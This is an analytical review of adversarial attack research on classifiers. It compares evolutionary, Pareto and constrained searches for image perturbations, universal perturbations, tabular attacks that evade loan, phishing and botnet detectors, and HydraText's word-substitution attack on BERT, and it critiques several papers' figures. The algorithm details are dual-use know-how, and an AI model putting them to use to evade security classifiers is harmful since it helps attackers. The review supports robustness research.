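With one objective, the search can rank any two candidates that do not tie. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate that if m objectives are independent, one of two random candidates dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1), which is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three and 1/64 for seven. In their test problems, under 5% of all solutions were on the front with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with 20. Deb and Jain explain that with many objectives, non-dominated candidates fill most of the population and leave little room for new ones.

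When objectives conflict, as O1 and O2 do, one solution dominates another even less often than when the objectives are independent. Suppose a parent changes 10 pixels and has an O1 of 0.50, and its child changes 12 and has an O1 of 0.42. GADE ranks the child higher. In the two-objective variants, neither dominates, so the parent competes with its child for survival and for the chance to reproduce. Most steps towards a successful attack have this form, because the search starts with very few changed pixels and has to add more.

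The two-objective population must also cover a front made up largely of failed attacks. If the smallest successful attack changes 54 pixels, there can be a non-dominated failed attack for every count from 1 to 53, all competing for the population's 20 places. In the Delft experiments, this probably matters more than the general difficulty with many objectives. The extra time came almost entirely from the number of generations, since each generation took about six seconds in both 2023 attacks.

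The feasibility rule would avoid much of the delay. A search could rank failures by O1 alone, as GADE does, and rank successes by pixel count. It should then reach its first success about as quickly as GADE and use the extra generations to remove pixels. SA-MOO works this way with l2 size, but neither Delft study includes this variant.

### A shrinking step after the attack

An attacker could also run GADE first and remove unnecessary changes afterwards. The 2024 study tests a shrinking step like this on attacks from all five variants. The algorithm picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, as long as the attack still works. If the pixel reaches its original colour, the algorithm removes it from the list of changed pixels. It stops after 30 failures in a row or after 100,000 rounds.

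These are the results for the spaniel. Colour change is the total over all pixels and channels, in intensity levels.

| Variant | Pixels before | Pixels after | Colour change before | Colour change after | Time for shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADE | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 | 34 seconds |
| NSGA-II-DE | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 | 18 seconds |
| NSGA-III-DE | 20 | 5 | 4,875 | 1,268 | 19 seconds |
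| AGE-MOEA-DE | 48 | 9 | 12,884 | 2,692 | 44 seconds |
| MOEA/D-DE | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 | 82 minutes |

The gap between GADE and NSGA-II-DE fell from 12 pixels to one. GADE with shrinking also did far better than NSGA-II-DE without it, changing 3 pixels instead of 16. Even the best two-objective search had left eight times as many changed pixels as its attack needed. (For NSGA-II-DE, Bartlett and colleagues quote reductions of 43% in colour change and 40% in pixels, but the figures in the table give about 88% for both.)

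The shrinking step worked mainly by reducing the number of altered pixels. For NSGA-II-DE, the average change to each colour channel of an altered pixel fell only slightly, from about 98 levels to 92, and for GADE it rose from 89 to 121.

Bartlett and colleagues also plot median pixel counts after shrinking for the other pictures and conclude that NSGA-II-DE remains the best variant. They report no significance test for this comparison and do not give the variants equal total time. On the 2023 averages, Pixel-SOO finished about six minutes before Pixel-MOO. If the spaniel picture is typical, shrinking would take about half a minute of those six, and the attacker could use the rest to restart GADE and keep the smallest result.

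## Universal perturbations, where a constraint was compared with a Pareto search

The Delft attacks search for a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image to make the model misclassify as many as possible. Finding it takes a long search, but attacking a new image afterwards needs no queries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that such perturbations exist for ordinary ImageNet networks.

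### Why success becomes a rate

A universal perturbation fools the model on some images but not others, so its success is measured as the share of images on which it fools the model. In an example with three images, a perturbation with two entries fools the model on image A if the first entry is at least 0.3, on image B if the second entry is at least 0.4, and on image C if the first entry is −0.5 or lower.

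| Limit on l2 size | Images fooled with separate perturbations | Images fooled with one shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| none | 3 | 2 |

The shared perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has size 0.5 and works on A and B. No shared perturbation works on both A and C, because they need opposite changes. A search for a shared perturbation must therefore consider success and size together.

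This front also has a point, (0.3, 0), that a weighted sum misses. Fooling the first image takes a perturbation of size 0.3, and fooling the second as well takes only 0.2 more. Any weight that makes it worthwhile to fool the first image therefore makes it worthwhile to fool both, whereas a norm limit of 0.3 returns the missing point.

The perturbations that fool different images conflict less on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the smallest adversarial perturbations of different images point in related directions. A random pattern built from 100 of these common directions fooled the network CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random pattern of the same size.

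Their white-box algorithm takes a size limit and a target success rate. It goes through the training images, and whenever the current pattern fails on one, it adds the smallest change that would move that image across the decision boundary. It then shrinks the pattern back to the limit if necessary. They measure the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. With an l2 limit of 2,000, which is about 5 of 255 intensity levels per colour value, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 82%.

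Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot fooling rate against size by scaling a finished pattern up and down. This needs no further search, but it can miss better patterns at other sizes. In the three-image example, no scaled-down version of (0.3, 0.4) fools any image, although (0.3, 0) fools one.

### The 2024 comparison

*Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of evolving a universal perturbation. Both use a genetic algorithm with whole-number changes to the colour values. The Pareto version maximises misclassification and minimises the mean squared error between the original and attacked images, which is the squared l2 size divided by the number of colour values. The constrained version maximises only misclassification. It limits every colour change to fixed bounds and gives no reward to a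 candidate that exceeds them.

Gupta and colleagues favoured the constrained version. Three of them later worked on *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* with Shiqi Wang, which explains that there is little point in making a perturbation less visible once it is below an acceptable threshold. This is sensible if the attacker knows the threshold, because a Pareto search then uses part of its population to make perturbations less visible than they need to be.

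The 2024 attack reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared error of 393.59. Wang and colleagues quote these figures but give none for the Pareto version, so their account doesn't show how much the constraint helped.

An error of 393.59 means a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value, nearly four times that in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' pattern. The bounds may have been too loose to keep the pattern inconspicuous. Wang and colleagues describe limiting the change to each pixel to one standard deviation of its value across the training images. If these standard deviations are close to those they list for whole colour channels, the bounds allow changes of up to about 58 levels.

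### A penalty with a shrinking limit

Wang and colleagues replace the whole-number changes with decimal ones and the fixed bounds in the fitness function with a penalty. The algorithm maximises

Γ(Δ) − λ · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε),

where Δ is the shared perturbation, Γ is the misclassification rate, ‖Δ‖ is the l2 size and λ is a constant. There is no penalty up to the limit ε. Above it, each additional unit of size costs λ.

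The limit shrinks exponentially over 64 generations:

ε = 85 · (35/85)^(g/64), where g is the generation.

The limit is 68.1 after 16 generations, 54.5 halfway through, 43.7 after 48 and 35 at the end. The initial perturbations exceed even the first limit. Wang and colleagues intend the fast early fall to push the search towards smaller perturbations, and the slower later fall to let it concentrate on causing errors.

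Each generation has these steps:

1. Score the 50 candidates on a batch of 64 images. The batch changes every four generations, to prevent the pattern from fitting only a few images.
2. Choose parents by tournaments, and make children by taking each entry from either parent with equal probability.
3. Set some entries to zero at random, an operation called pixel cleaning. The algorithm skips this step once the perturbations are below the limit.
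4. Mutate some candidates by replacing 0.5% of their entries with new random values.
5. Replace all the parents with the children.

The probabilities of recombination and mutation also fall during the run, from 0.9 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.2.

Step 5 removes elitism, the rule that carries the best candidate into the next generation unchanged. With elitism, a large random perturbation from the first generation ranked first for the entire run. Wang and colleagues explain that pixel cleaning made its children less effective, and that the children didn't shrink fast enough to keep up with the limit.

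The second half of this explanation is incomplete, because the old perturbation didn't shrink. When the limit falls by 1, every candidate already above it loses λ from its score, so their order doesn't change. The large perturbation can stay ahead if λ is too small to outweigh its higher misclassification rate. Another possible cause is that the program kept the perturbation's original score instead of recalculating it for the new limit and image batch.

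Removing elitism solves the problem but can lose good perturbations. The attacker could instead save promising candidates outside the population and test them all on the same images at the end.

### What the penalty method achieved

Wang and colleagues evolved the pattern on GoogLeNet and then tried it on two other networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points |
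|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 45.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 22.9 |

Surprisingly, the pattern did more damage to ResNet-50 than to the network used in the search.

The l2 size fell from about 110 to 40 during the run, and the final mean squared error was below 50. The l2 sizes are for standardised images. On the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, a size of 40 is about 2,300, close to the limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.

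A final size of 40 is also above the final limit of 35. The penalty permits this because, above the limit, the fitness is a weighted sum of success and size. Wang and colleagues don't report λ, but if it were 0.01, a perturbation of size 40 with a misclassification rate of 60% would score 0.55 and beat one of size 35 with a rate of 54%.

On the batches of 64 images, misclassification rose from 51.56% (33 images) in the first generation to 54.69% (35 images) in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The search mainly reduced the perturbation's size. GoogLeNet misclassifies 30% of images without an attack, or about 19 in a batch of 64. A comparison with a random pattern of size 40 would have helped show how many of the additional errors came from evolution.

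The new pattern is better than the 2024 attack on both objectives. It reduces GoogLeNet's accuracy to 40.6%, compared with 44.6% for the earlier attack, and has less than an eighth of the mean squared error. But Wang and colleagues changed the encoding, fitness function, limit, selection and image batches at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The number of generations fell from 1,408 to 64, but this doesn't establish that the new attack needs fewer queries, because the total also depends on the population and batch sizes. The new run needs about 205,000 queries (50 candidates × 64 generations × 64 images).

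### Whether a constraint makes the search easier

Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about the result they set out to explain. They first write that the constrained version did better in 2024. They later write that the Pareto version "works more efficiently" and that they confirm this, but then argue for the constraint. The published summary of Gupta and colleagues' study supports the constrained version, so the later sentence probably swaps the two names. The confirmation is only theoretical, because the 2026 experiments don't include a Pareto search.

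One of their arguments, a familiar one, is that a norm limit can reach points that a weighted sum misses. The three-image example shows that this can happen with universal perturbations. But this argument is no reason to prefer a constraint to a Pareto search such as NSGA-II, which doesn't use weights either.

They also argue that limiting the perturbation size can speed up convergence because the algorithm has a smaller region to search. It can, but a smaller region isn't necessarily easier to search. The number of variables stays the same, and some of the excluded perturbations may be useful steps towards a better solution.

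In *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization*, Qian, Yu and Zhou (2015) proved that turning a constraint into a second objective can make a search much faster. They studied problems of choosing which items to include in a set. One of their algorithms keeps a single candidate and penalises it for violating the constraint, while the other keeps every non-dominated trade-off between the original objective and constraint violation.

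A small example shows how the second algorithm can do better. Suppose an attacker must fool a model on four images with the smallest possible perturbation. One large change adds 10 to the perturbation's size and works on all four images. Four small changes add 1 each, and each works on a different image. If the penalised search has found the large change, it has to replace it with all four small ones in a single step, because adding a small change first increases the size and removing the large one first violates the constraint.

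The Pareto search also keeps the empty set, which has zero perturbation size and fools the model on no images. It can then add the small changes one at a time. Each partial set is non-dominated because it is the smallest perturbation that fools the model on that many images. All four small changes together have a perturbation size of 4 and dominate the large change.

For a broad class of such covering problems, Qian and colleagues proved that the penalised search can need exponentially more time to find a good approximate solution. Their proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that an item never helps more when added to a larger set. Neural networks don't have to behave this way, because two pixel changes may work only together. The theorem doesn't predict which universal attack will be faster, but it rules out a general claim that constraints speed up a search. *Search biases in constrained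 evolutionary optimization* analyses when treating a constraint as an objective should work and when it should fail.

A fair experiment would give the Pareto and constrained versions the same encoding, operators and total number of queries, then compare their success rates at equal perturbation sizes. The constrained version could split its queries among several size limits. Wang and colleagues' shrinking limit might give several points on the trade-off curve in one run, if the attacker saves the best pattern at each stage and tests them all on the same images.

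### A series of constrained searches

Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues had already run a constrained search at several limits. Their 2020 paper, *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability*, introduces DEceit, which uses differential evolution to find a universal perturbation. The attacker fixes the number of pixels and the largest change to any colour value, and the algorithm maximises the number of images whose label changes. These are the results on GoogLeNet, with mean squared errors calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios:

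| Pixels changed | Limit per colour value | Fooling rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 levels | 44.4% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 30 | 54.6% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 61.6% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 66.9% | 7.4 |
| 50,176 (all) | 10 | 85.0% | 31 |

No row dominates another, so the attacker can choose among six compromises, one from each run. The runs don't isolate the effect of the pixel count, because the permitted change per colour value also varies.

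The sparse results are hard to believe. An error of 0.008 spread over ten pixels means a typical change of only six levels in each colour channel and an l2 size of about 35, compared with 2,000 for the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Either the signal-to-noise ratios or the fooling rates for the sparsest attacks are probably wrong.

The last row is more plausible, and it is a stronger benchmark for Wang and colleagues' 2026 attack than the one they chose. DEceit is also an evolutionary black-box attack, and at a mean squared error of 31 it left only 15% of GoogLeNet's predictions unchanged. After the 2026 attack, GoogLeNet still classified 40.6% of images correctly. However, Ghosh and colleagues ran DEceit with 50 candidates for 50 iterations and tested each candidate on 20,000 images, which took about 50 million queries per run. That is nearly 250 times the query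 budget of the 2026 attack, so the results don't show which algorithm searches more efficiently.

### A separate penalty for each example

With gradients, an attacker can adjust the penalty during the search instead of fixing λ beforehand. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest shared δ that makes a model misclassify every training example from one class. Their method minimises an augmented Lagrangian. Leaving out the terms for other constraints, it is

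½‖δ‖² + Σ (μᵢvᵢ + ½ρᵢvᵢ²).

Until example i is misclassified, vᵢ measures how far it is from misclassification. The algorithm alternates between improving δ and raising the multiplier μᵢ for examples on which the attack still fails. The squared term, with its own weight ρᵢ, pushes δ towards causing misclassification even when the multipliers are poorly set. Unlike the single λ in the 2026 evolutionary attack, these per-example multipliers and weights put more pressure on examples not yet misclassified.

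Requiring success on every example can make the problem impossible, as with images A and C earlier. The method may still return a useful perturbation, and Nishad and colleagues report its success rate. On financial, network, medical and industrial data, this rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. These datasets also restrict which combinations of values are valid, so the gain doesn't come only from how the method treats misclassification.

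### Success against detection

The photo-filter attack of Baia and colleagues trades off success against detection instead of perturbation size. Filters can change a whole picture considerably and leave it looking natural, so a small norm isn't the right requirement.

A follow-up by Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021), *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, adds image quality as a third objective. An outer genetic algorithm chooses the filters and their order. For each sequence, an inner evolution strategy tries small random changes to the filter settings, then adjusts the settings in the direction that improves fitness. To measure quality, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct clean images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the filters have altered a picture too much.

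They optimised the attack on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the other 9,800 in the test set. The detector was feature squeezing, which checks whether a model's prediction changes when the image is simplified.

| Filters | Success on test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.87% | 2.44% |
| 6 | 78.59% | 1.92% |
| 7 | 79.51% | 2.33% |
| 8 | 79.18% | 1.21% |

High success and low detection hardly conflict here. The eight-filter attack dominates those with five and six filters, and its success rate is only 0.33 percentage points below that of the seven-filter attack. A constrained search that maximised success with detection below 5% could have accepted any of the four attacks. Detection was also a coarse objective during optimisation, since a 1.2% detection rate on 200 images means only about two detected images.

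The more important conflict was with image quality. Longer sequences sometimes gave pictures a dull, sandblasted look that the reconstruction error didn't penalise enough. Baia, Milani and Poggioni report no quality scores for the four attacks, so the table leaves out image quality, which might justify using fewer filters.

The algorithm returns one "best" configuration rather than a front, and the researchers don't explain how it weighs the three objectives to make that choice. The inner search also needs a single fitness value to estimate a direction of improvement, so the method must combine the objectives somehow at that stage, even though they describe it as multi-objective.

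## Tabular data and text, where a small change must also be valid

Suppose a lender's model assesses a loan of 10,000 at 1% interest a month, repaid over 36 months. The monthly instalment has to be 332.14, because it follows from the other three fields:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1),

where I is the instalment, L the loan, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. An attacker who lowers only the instalment, by 10, makes a tiny change by any norm. But no loan on those terms can exist, and the lender's software can reject the record. To make it valid again, the attacker could also lower the loan to about 9,699, which makes the perturbation larger. A norm therefore prefers the impossible record to the possible one.

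Changing an image's pixels slightly rarely makes it invalid. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that tabular attacks based on lp norms often produce records unlike the original data, which makes the attacks easier to detect.

### Turning rules into a penalty

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, let the user write down such rules, called domain constraints, as formulas. Their framework converts each rule into a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and positive otherwise:

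| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several permitted values | the distance to the nearest one |
| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

Lowering only the instalment by 10 gives a penalty of 10. The total penalty is the sum over all rules, so it depends on the units of each field. An instalment that is wrong by 10 adds ten times as much to the total as a count that is wrong by 1, unless someone rescales the fields.

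Some penalties are tiny even when a record is invalid. One rule for web addresses requires at least one slash if "http" appears, so either the number of "http"s must be at most 0 or the number of slashes must be above 0. An address with one "http" and no slashes has penalties of 1 and τ for the two parts, and the penalty for the whole rule is the smaller of these, τ. Repairing the address would barely lower the penalty, so the penalty does little to guide the search towards a repair.

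### How MoEvA2 searches

MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack in the same paper, minimises three objectives:

- the model's probability for the record's current class, such as "phishing";
- the distance from the original record, measured by l2 in the experiments;
- the total penalty.

It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients, and it works like this:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record. They obey every rule, and this worked better than random starting records.
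2. Recombine pairs of parents by swapping a stretch of fields between them.
3. Mutate the fields that the attacker can change, keeping each within its permitted range.
4. Choose the survivors from parents and children by dominance on the three objectives and then by reference directions, much as NSGA-III does.
5. Return to step 2 until the generation limit.

At the end, the attack succeeds if a single record has a probability below the classification threshold, a distance of at most ε and a penalty of exactly zero.

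Simonetto and colleagues argue that recombination helps preserve validity because children keep their parents' values. This works only if related fields stay together. For example, with the same loan and interest rate, a 60-month term requires an instalment of 222.44. If a child takes the 60-month term from one valid parent and the instalment of 332.14 from another, its instalment is 109.70 too high.

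The attacker knows the limits on distance and penalty beforehand and needs only one acceptable record, so the Pareto front has little value as a result. Maintaining it may still help the search, because an invalid record that the model misclassifies can stay in the population until a later change makes it valid.

### Comparison with C-PGD

The paper's gradient attack, C-PGD, extends projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard norm-limited attack. C-PGD maximises the classification loss minus the total penalty. After each step, a repair function corrects fields whose rules have no usable gradient.

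Simonetto and colleagues tested neural networks on two datasets. One has 47 fields describing loans, with 10 rules relating the fields. The other has 756 fields describing network traffic, with 360 such rules. In the second, the attacker tries to disguise traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The researchers also paired ordinary PGD with a solver that looks for a valid record near PGD's result.

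| Attack | Loans: valid and within the limit | Loans: fools the model | Loans: both | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% |

On the botnet data, every record PGD produced fooled the model, but none still did after the solver had made them all valid. Simonetto and colleagues say C-PGD failed on this data because the gradients of so many penalties point in different directions.

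The size limits also matter. With every field rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit on l2 size, ε, was 0.2 for loans and 4 for botnet traffic. Flipping a yes-or-no field has an l2 size of 1, so the limit rules out any such change for loans but allows up to 16 for botnet traffic.

MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations on loans and 1,000 on botnet traffic, where 100 generations had given a success rate of only 12.9%. Doubling C-PGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its success rate on loans only slightly, from 9.9% to 10.8%.

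The researchers also attacked random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients. MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.5% of loans, 5.4% of botnet records, 39.3% of malware files and 31.9% of phishing addresses. An older attack that did not enforce the rules succeeded on 8.5% of phishing addresses and on none of the other data. MoEvA2 found valid records for almost every loan, and records that the forest misclassified for 61.8% of loans, but often no single record was both valid and misclassified.

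### Two defences

The first defence was to retrain the model on MoEvA2's adversarial records. The second added new fields and rules. Each new field is 1 if exactly one of two existing fields is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. If an attacker pushes one of the two below its average, the new field has to flip as well. These are MoEvA2's success rates:

| Model | No defence | Retraining | Extra rules | Both |
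|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.5% | 82.0% | 80.4% | about 77% |
| Random forest, loans | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| Random forest, botnet | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Random forest, phishing | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

On the botnet neural network, either defence alone reduced success from 100% to below 1%.

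The extra rules look easy to satisfy, since an attacker could recompute the new fields after every change. But if these fields count towards the distance, flipping just one produces a distance five times the limit for loans, so some of the protection may come from the size limit rather than the rules. In practice the lender's software would calculate the new fields, so there is no obvious reason to count them towards the distance.

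### A stronger gradient attack

Three years later, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, concluded that C-PGD was a weak example of a gradient attack. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls, adds momentum, and starts from both the original record and a random point nearby. After each step, it recalculates every field, such as the instalment, that a rule defines in terms of other fields.

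They also combined the two approaches in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table shows the share of records still classified correctly and the running time in seconds for five of the 20 combinations of dataset and neural network. Invalid records count as failed attacks.

| Dataset and network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
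|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% (1 s) | 18.2% (75 s) | 8.9% (17 s) |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% (5 s) | 10.7% (124 s) | 7.9% (83 s) |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% (1 s) | 24.1% (49 s) | 2.4% (13 s) |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% (4 s) | 40.8% (107 s) | 40.8% (116 s) |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% (5 s) | 13.9% (77 s) | 5.3% (25 s) |

CAPGD did better than MoEvA2 in 10 of the 20 combinations, worse in eight and the same in two, though a few of the differences are tiny. It took 1 to 9 seconds, compared with 48 to 165 for MoEvA2, so much of MoEvA2's original advantage came from comparison with a weak attack. But the two attacks often succeed on different records, and CAA was at least as strong as either in every case.

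CAPGD failed on botnet traffic, and MoEvA2 had probably not reached its best result after 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, or about 10,000 queries per record. With 1,000 generations, VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2% and another network's fell from 94.0% to zero, but two others still classified about 95% of records correctly.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 models. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks without validity constraints did not predict robustness to attacks with them. Adversarial training often helped, raising one phishing detector's accuracy under attack from 58% to 90%. These accuracies were measured only on the class the attacker wants to escape, so a model that labelled everything as phishing would also look robust.

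The evolutionary stage also helped against newer models. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabICL, a large pre-trained model that learns a new task from example records in its input. On phishing addresses, CAPGD reduced its accuracy from 96.7% to 82.9%, and adding MoEvA2 reduced it to 20.2%. The gradient stage does not apply to XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, but CAA still lowered its accuracy on phishing from 97.4% to 16.3%.

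### Repairing the record afterwards

An independent test was less favourable to MoEvA2. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, first run a gradient attack whose step sizes suit each field, then use a solver to find valid values for a small number of fields. They extract the rules automatically from the data. These are the shares of records for which each attack produced a valid record that fooled a neural network:

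| Attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |

C-PGD's lead over MoEvA2 on two datasets is hard to interpret because its size limit was too loose to restrict the attack much. CaFA's lead is more convincing, since its typical changes were much smaller than MoEvA2's on all three datasets. On the phishing dataset, MoEvA2 altered fewer fields (an average of 2.0, compared with 5.5 for CaFA), but its largest change averaged 20% of a field's range, compared with 0.9% for CaFA.

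Between 5% and 15% of genuine test records broke at least one of the automatically extracted rules, so checking attacks against these rules may have rejected some realistic ones.

Other ways of enforcing rules can also take little extra computation. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) added a validity step to two attacks that use only predicted labels, and their running time increased only slightly.

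Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that changing fewer fields helps keep a record valid. Without access to the rules, their gradient attack succeeded with valid records on 19.3% of phishing pages. When it also minimised the number of changed fields, its success rate rose to 47.4%. The original record already obeys the rules, and changing fewer fields disturbs fewer relationships between them.

### HydraText and an objective that helps the search

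In text, a changed sentence must still make sense and keep its meaning. HydraText, introduced in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), replaces words with others of similar meaning. In one example, changing "solid performance" to "dependable performance" made a model classify a positive film review as negative.

The attack has two main objectives. The first is to maximise a score that equals 1 if the model misclassifies the text, and otherwise equals 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct class. The second is to replace as few words as possible. The attack uses similarity in meaning to the original text, calculated by a separate language model, only to break ties between texts that are equal on both objectives.

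All successful attacks score 1 on the first objective, so the one with the fewest replaced words dominates the rest. The final population therefore contains at most one successful attack, and the attacker has no front to choose from. Liu and colleagues add the number of replaced words as an auxiliary objective to help solve what is really a single-objective problem, a technique called multi-objectivization.

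The population also keeps failed attacks with fewer replaced words, which can lead to better successes. Suppose it contains these four texts:

| Words replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | correct class at 95% |
| 1 | correct class at 80% |
| 2 | correct class at 60% |
| 5 | misclassified |

Suppose also that restoring any one of the five words makes the attack fail. A search that keeps only successes cannot shorten this attack one word at a time. HydraText can instead replace a third word in the two-word failure. If that fools the model, the new text dominates the five-word attack and replaces it. No child of the three failures can have more than three replaced words, so any child that succeeds is an improvement.

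This is the same advantage as in the earlier example of covering four images with small changes. Chao Qian, who worked on the proof about such problems, also co-wrote HydraText.

HydraText starts with a population containing only the original text. In each round, it picks a random member of the population and makes three new texts from it: one with one more replacement, one with a word restored, and one with a replacement swapped for another. It then removes dominated texts. It runs for at most 2,000 rounds, or 6,000 queries.

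If the model returns only a label, HydraText scores a failed attack by the number of words it replaces, on the grounds that more replacements usually bring a text closer to misclassification. This directly opposes the second objective, which is to replace fewer words, so no failed attack dominates another with a different number of replacements. The search keeps one failed attack for each number of replacements and tries random changes to them.

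### HydraText's results

Liu and colleagues tested three models on each of five datasets, using 44,237 inputs in total. The table shows their results for BERT, a language model, when attackers could see its class probabilities. TextFooler replaces words greedily in order of importance, and PSO is a population-based search with a single objective. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words replaced and the average number of queries.

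| Attack | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG News) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.3%; 5.8%; 221 | 57.5%; 12.9%; 338 | 85.9%; 10.8%; 81 |
| PSO | 99.9%; 4.5%; 2,912 | 66.4%; 13.6%; 5,126 | 89.2%; 10.7%; 160 |
| HydraText | 100%; 3.7%; 1,324 | 75.0%; 11.7%; 1,357 | 89.2%; 10.0%; 139 |

HydraText had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in nine of the 15 settings. Liu and colleagues write that it also replaced the smallest share of words in all of them, but their table shows one exception, where a genetic algorithm replaced 11.2% and HydraText 11.3%. The genetic algorithm succeeded much less often in that setting.

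Of these attacks, PSO gives the fairest comparison because it draws its replacement words from the same kind of source as HydraText. Even so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that HydraText's success rates are high because it uses three kinds of word change, while the other attacks generally use only one.

When the attacker could see only the model's predicted labels, HydraText was compared with GADe, a genetic algorithm that starts with a heavily altered text and keeps only successful attacks. HydraText succeeded more often in all 15 settings, but used 19.5% more queries on average. Against BERT on news topics, it succeeded 96.3% of the time and replaced 8.7% of words, compared with 91.3% and 11.9% for GADe. This fits the idea that keeping failed attacks helps the search, although the two methods also differ in their starting texts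 and word changes.

An attack on a text classifier is valid only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word, but the model is then right to change its answer. To check for this, five volunteers judged the sentiment of altered film reviews. They read the original sentiment in 77.8% of HydraText's texts, 66.7% of PSO's and 63.0% of GADe's, so more than a fifth of even HydraText's attacks were invalid. The paper describes a study of 400 texts, but the exact percentages cannot come from 400 texts per attack. They fit 27 texts per attack, or a multiple of 27. With 27 each, HydraText's lead over PSO would be only three texts.

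## Gradient, random and evolutionary search for a few pixels

HydraText counts the words it replaces but doesn't measure how much each replacement differs from the original. Similarly, the standard test of sparse attacks on images lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any colour. The attacker therefore doesn't have to limit the l2 size of the change, and the problem becomes mostly a discrete one of choosing which pixels to change. Gradients are less useful for choosing pixels than one might expect.

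### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS, the random search that Williams and Li adapted as a rival to SA-MOO, keeps one candidate and sees the model's class scores. Croce and colleagues designed it to work like this:

1. Pick k pixels at random, and set each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels and replace them with new random ones, again with random extreme colours.
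3. Query the model, and keep the new candidate only if its loss is lower.
4. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

The number of swapped pixels falls during the run. With k = 24 on CIFAR-10, it starts at four and ends at one.

Random swaps can be efficient because an attack rarely needs the very best pixels. For a linear model with 50,000 binary inputs, measuring each input's weight separately takes 50,000 queries. Croce and colleagues prove a bound which implies that swapping one input at a time takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average to find 50 inputs that are all among the 5,000 most useful.

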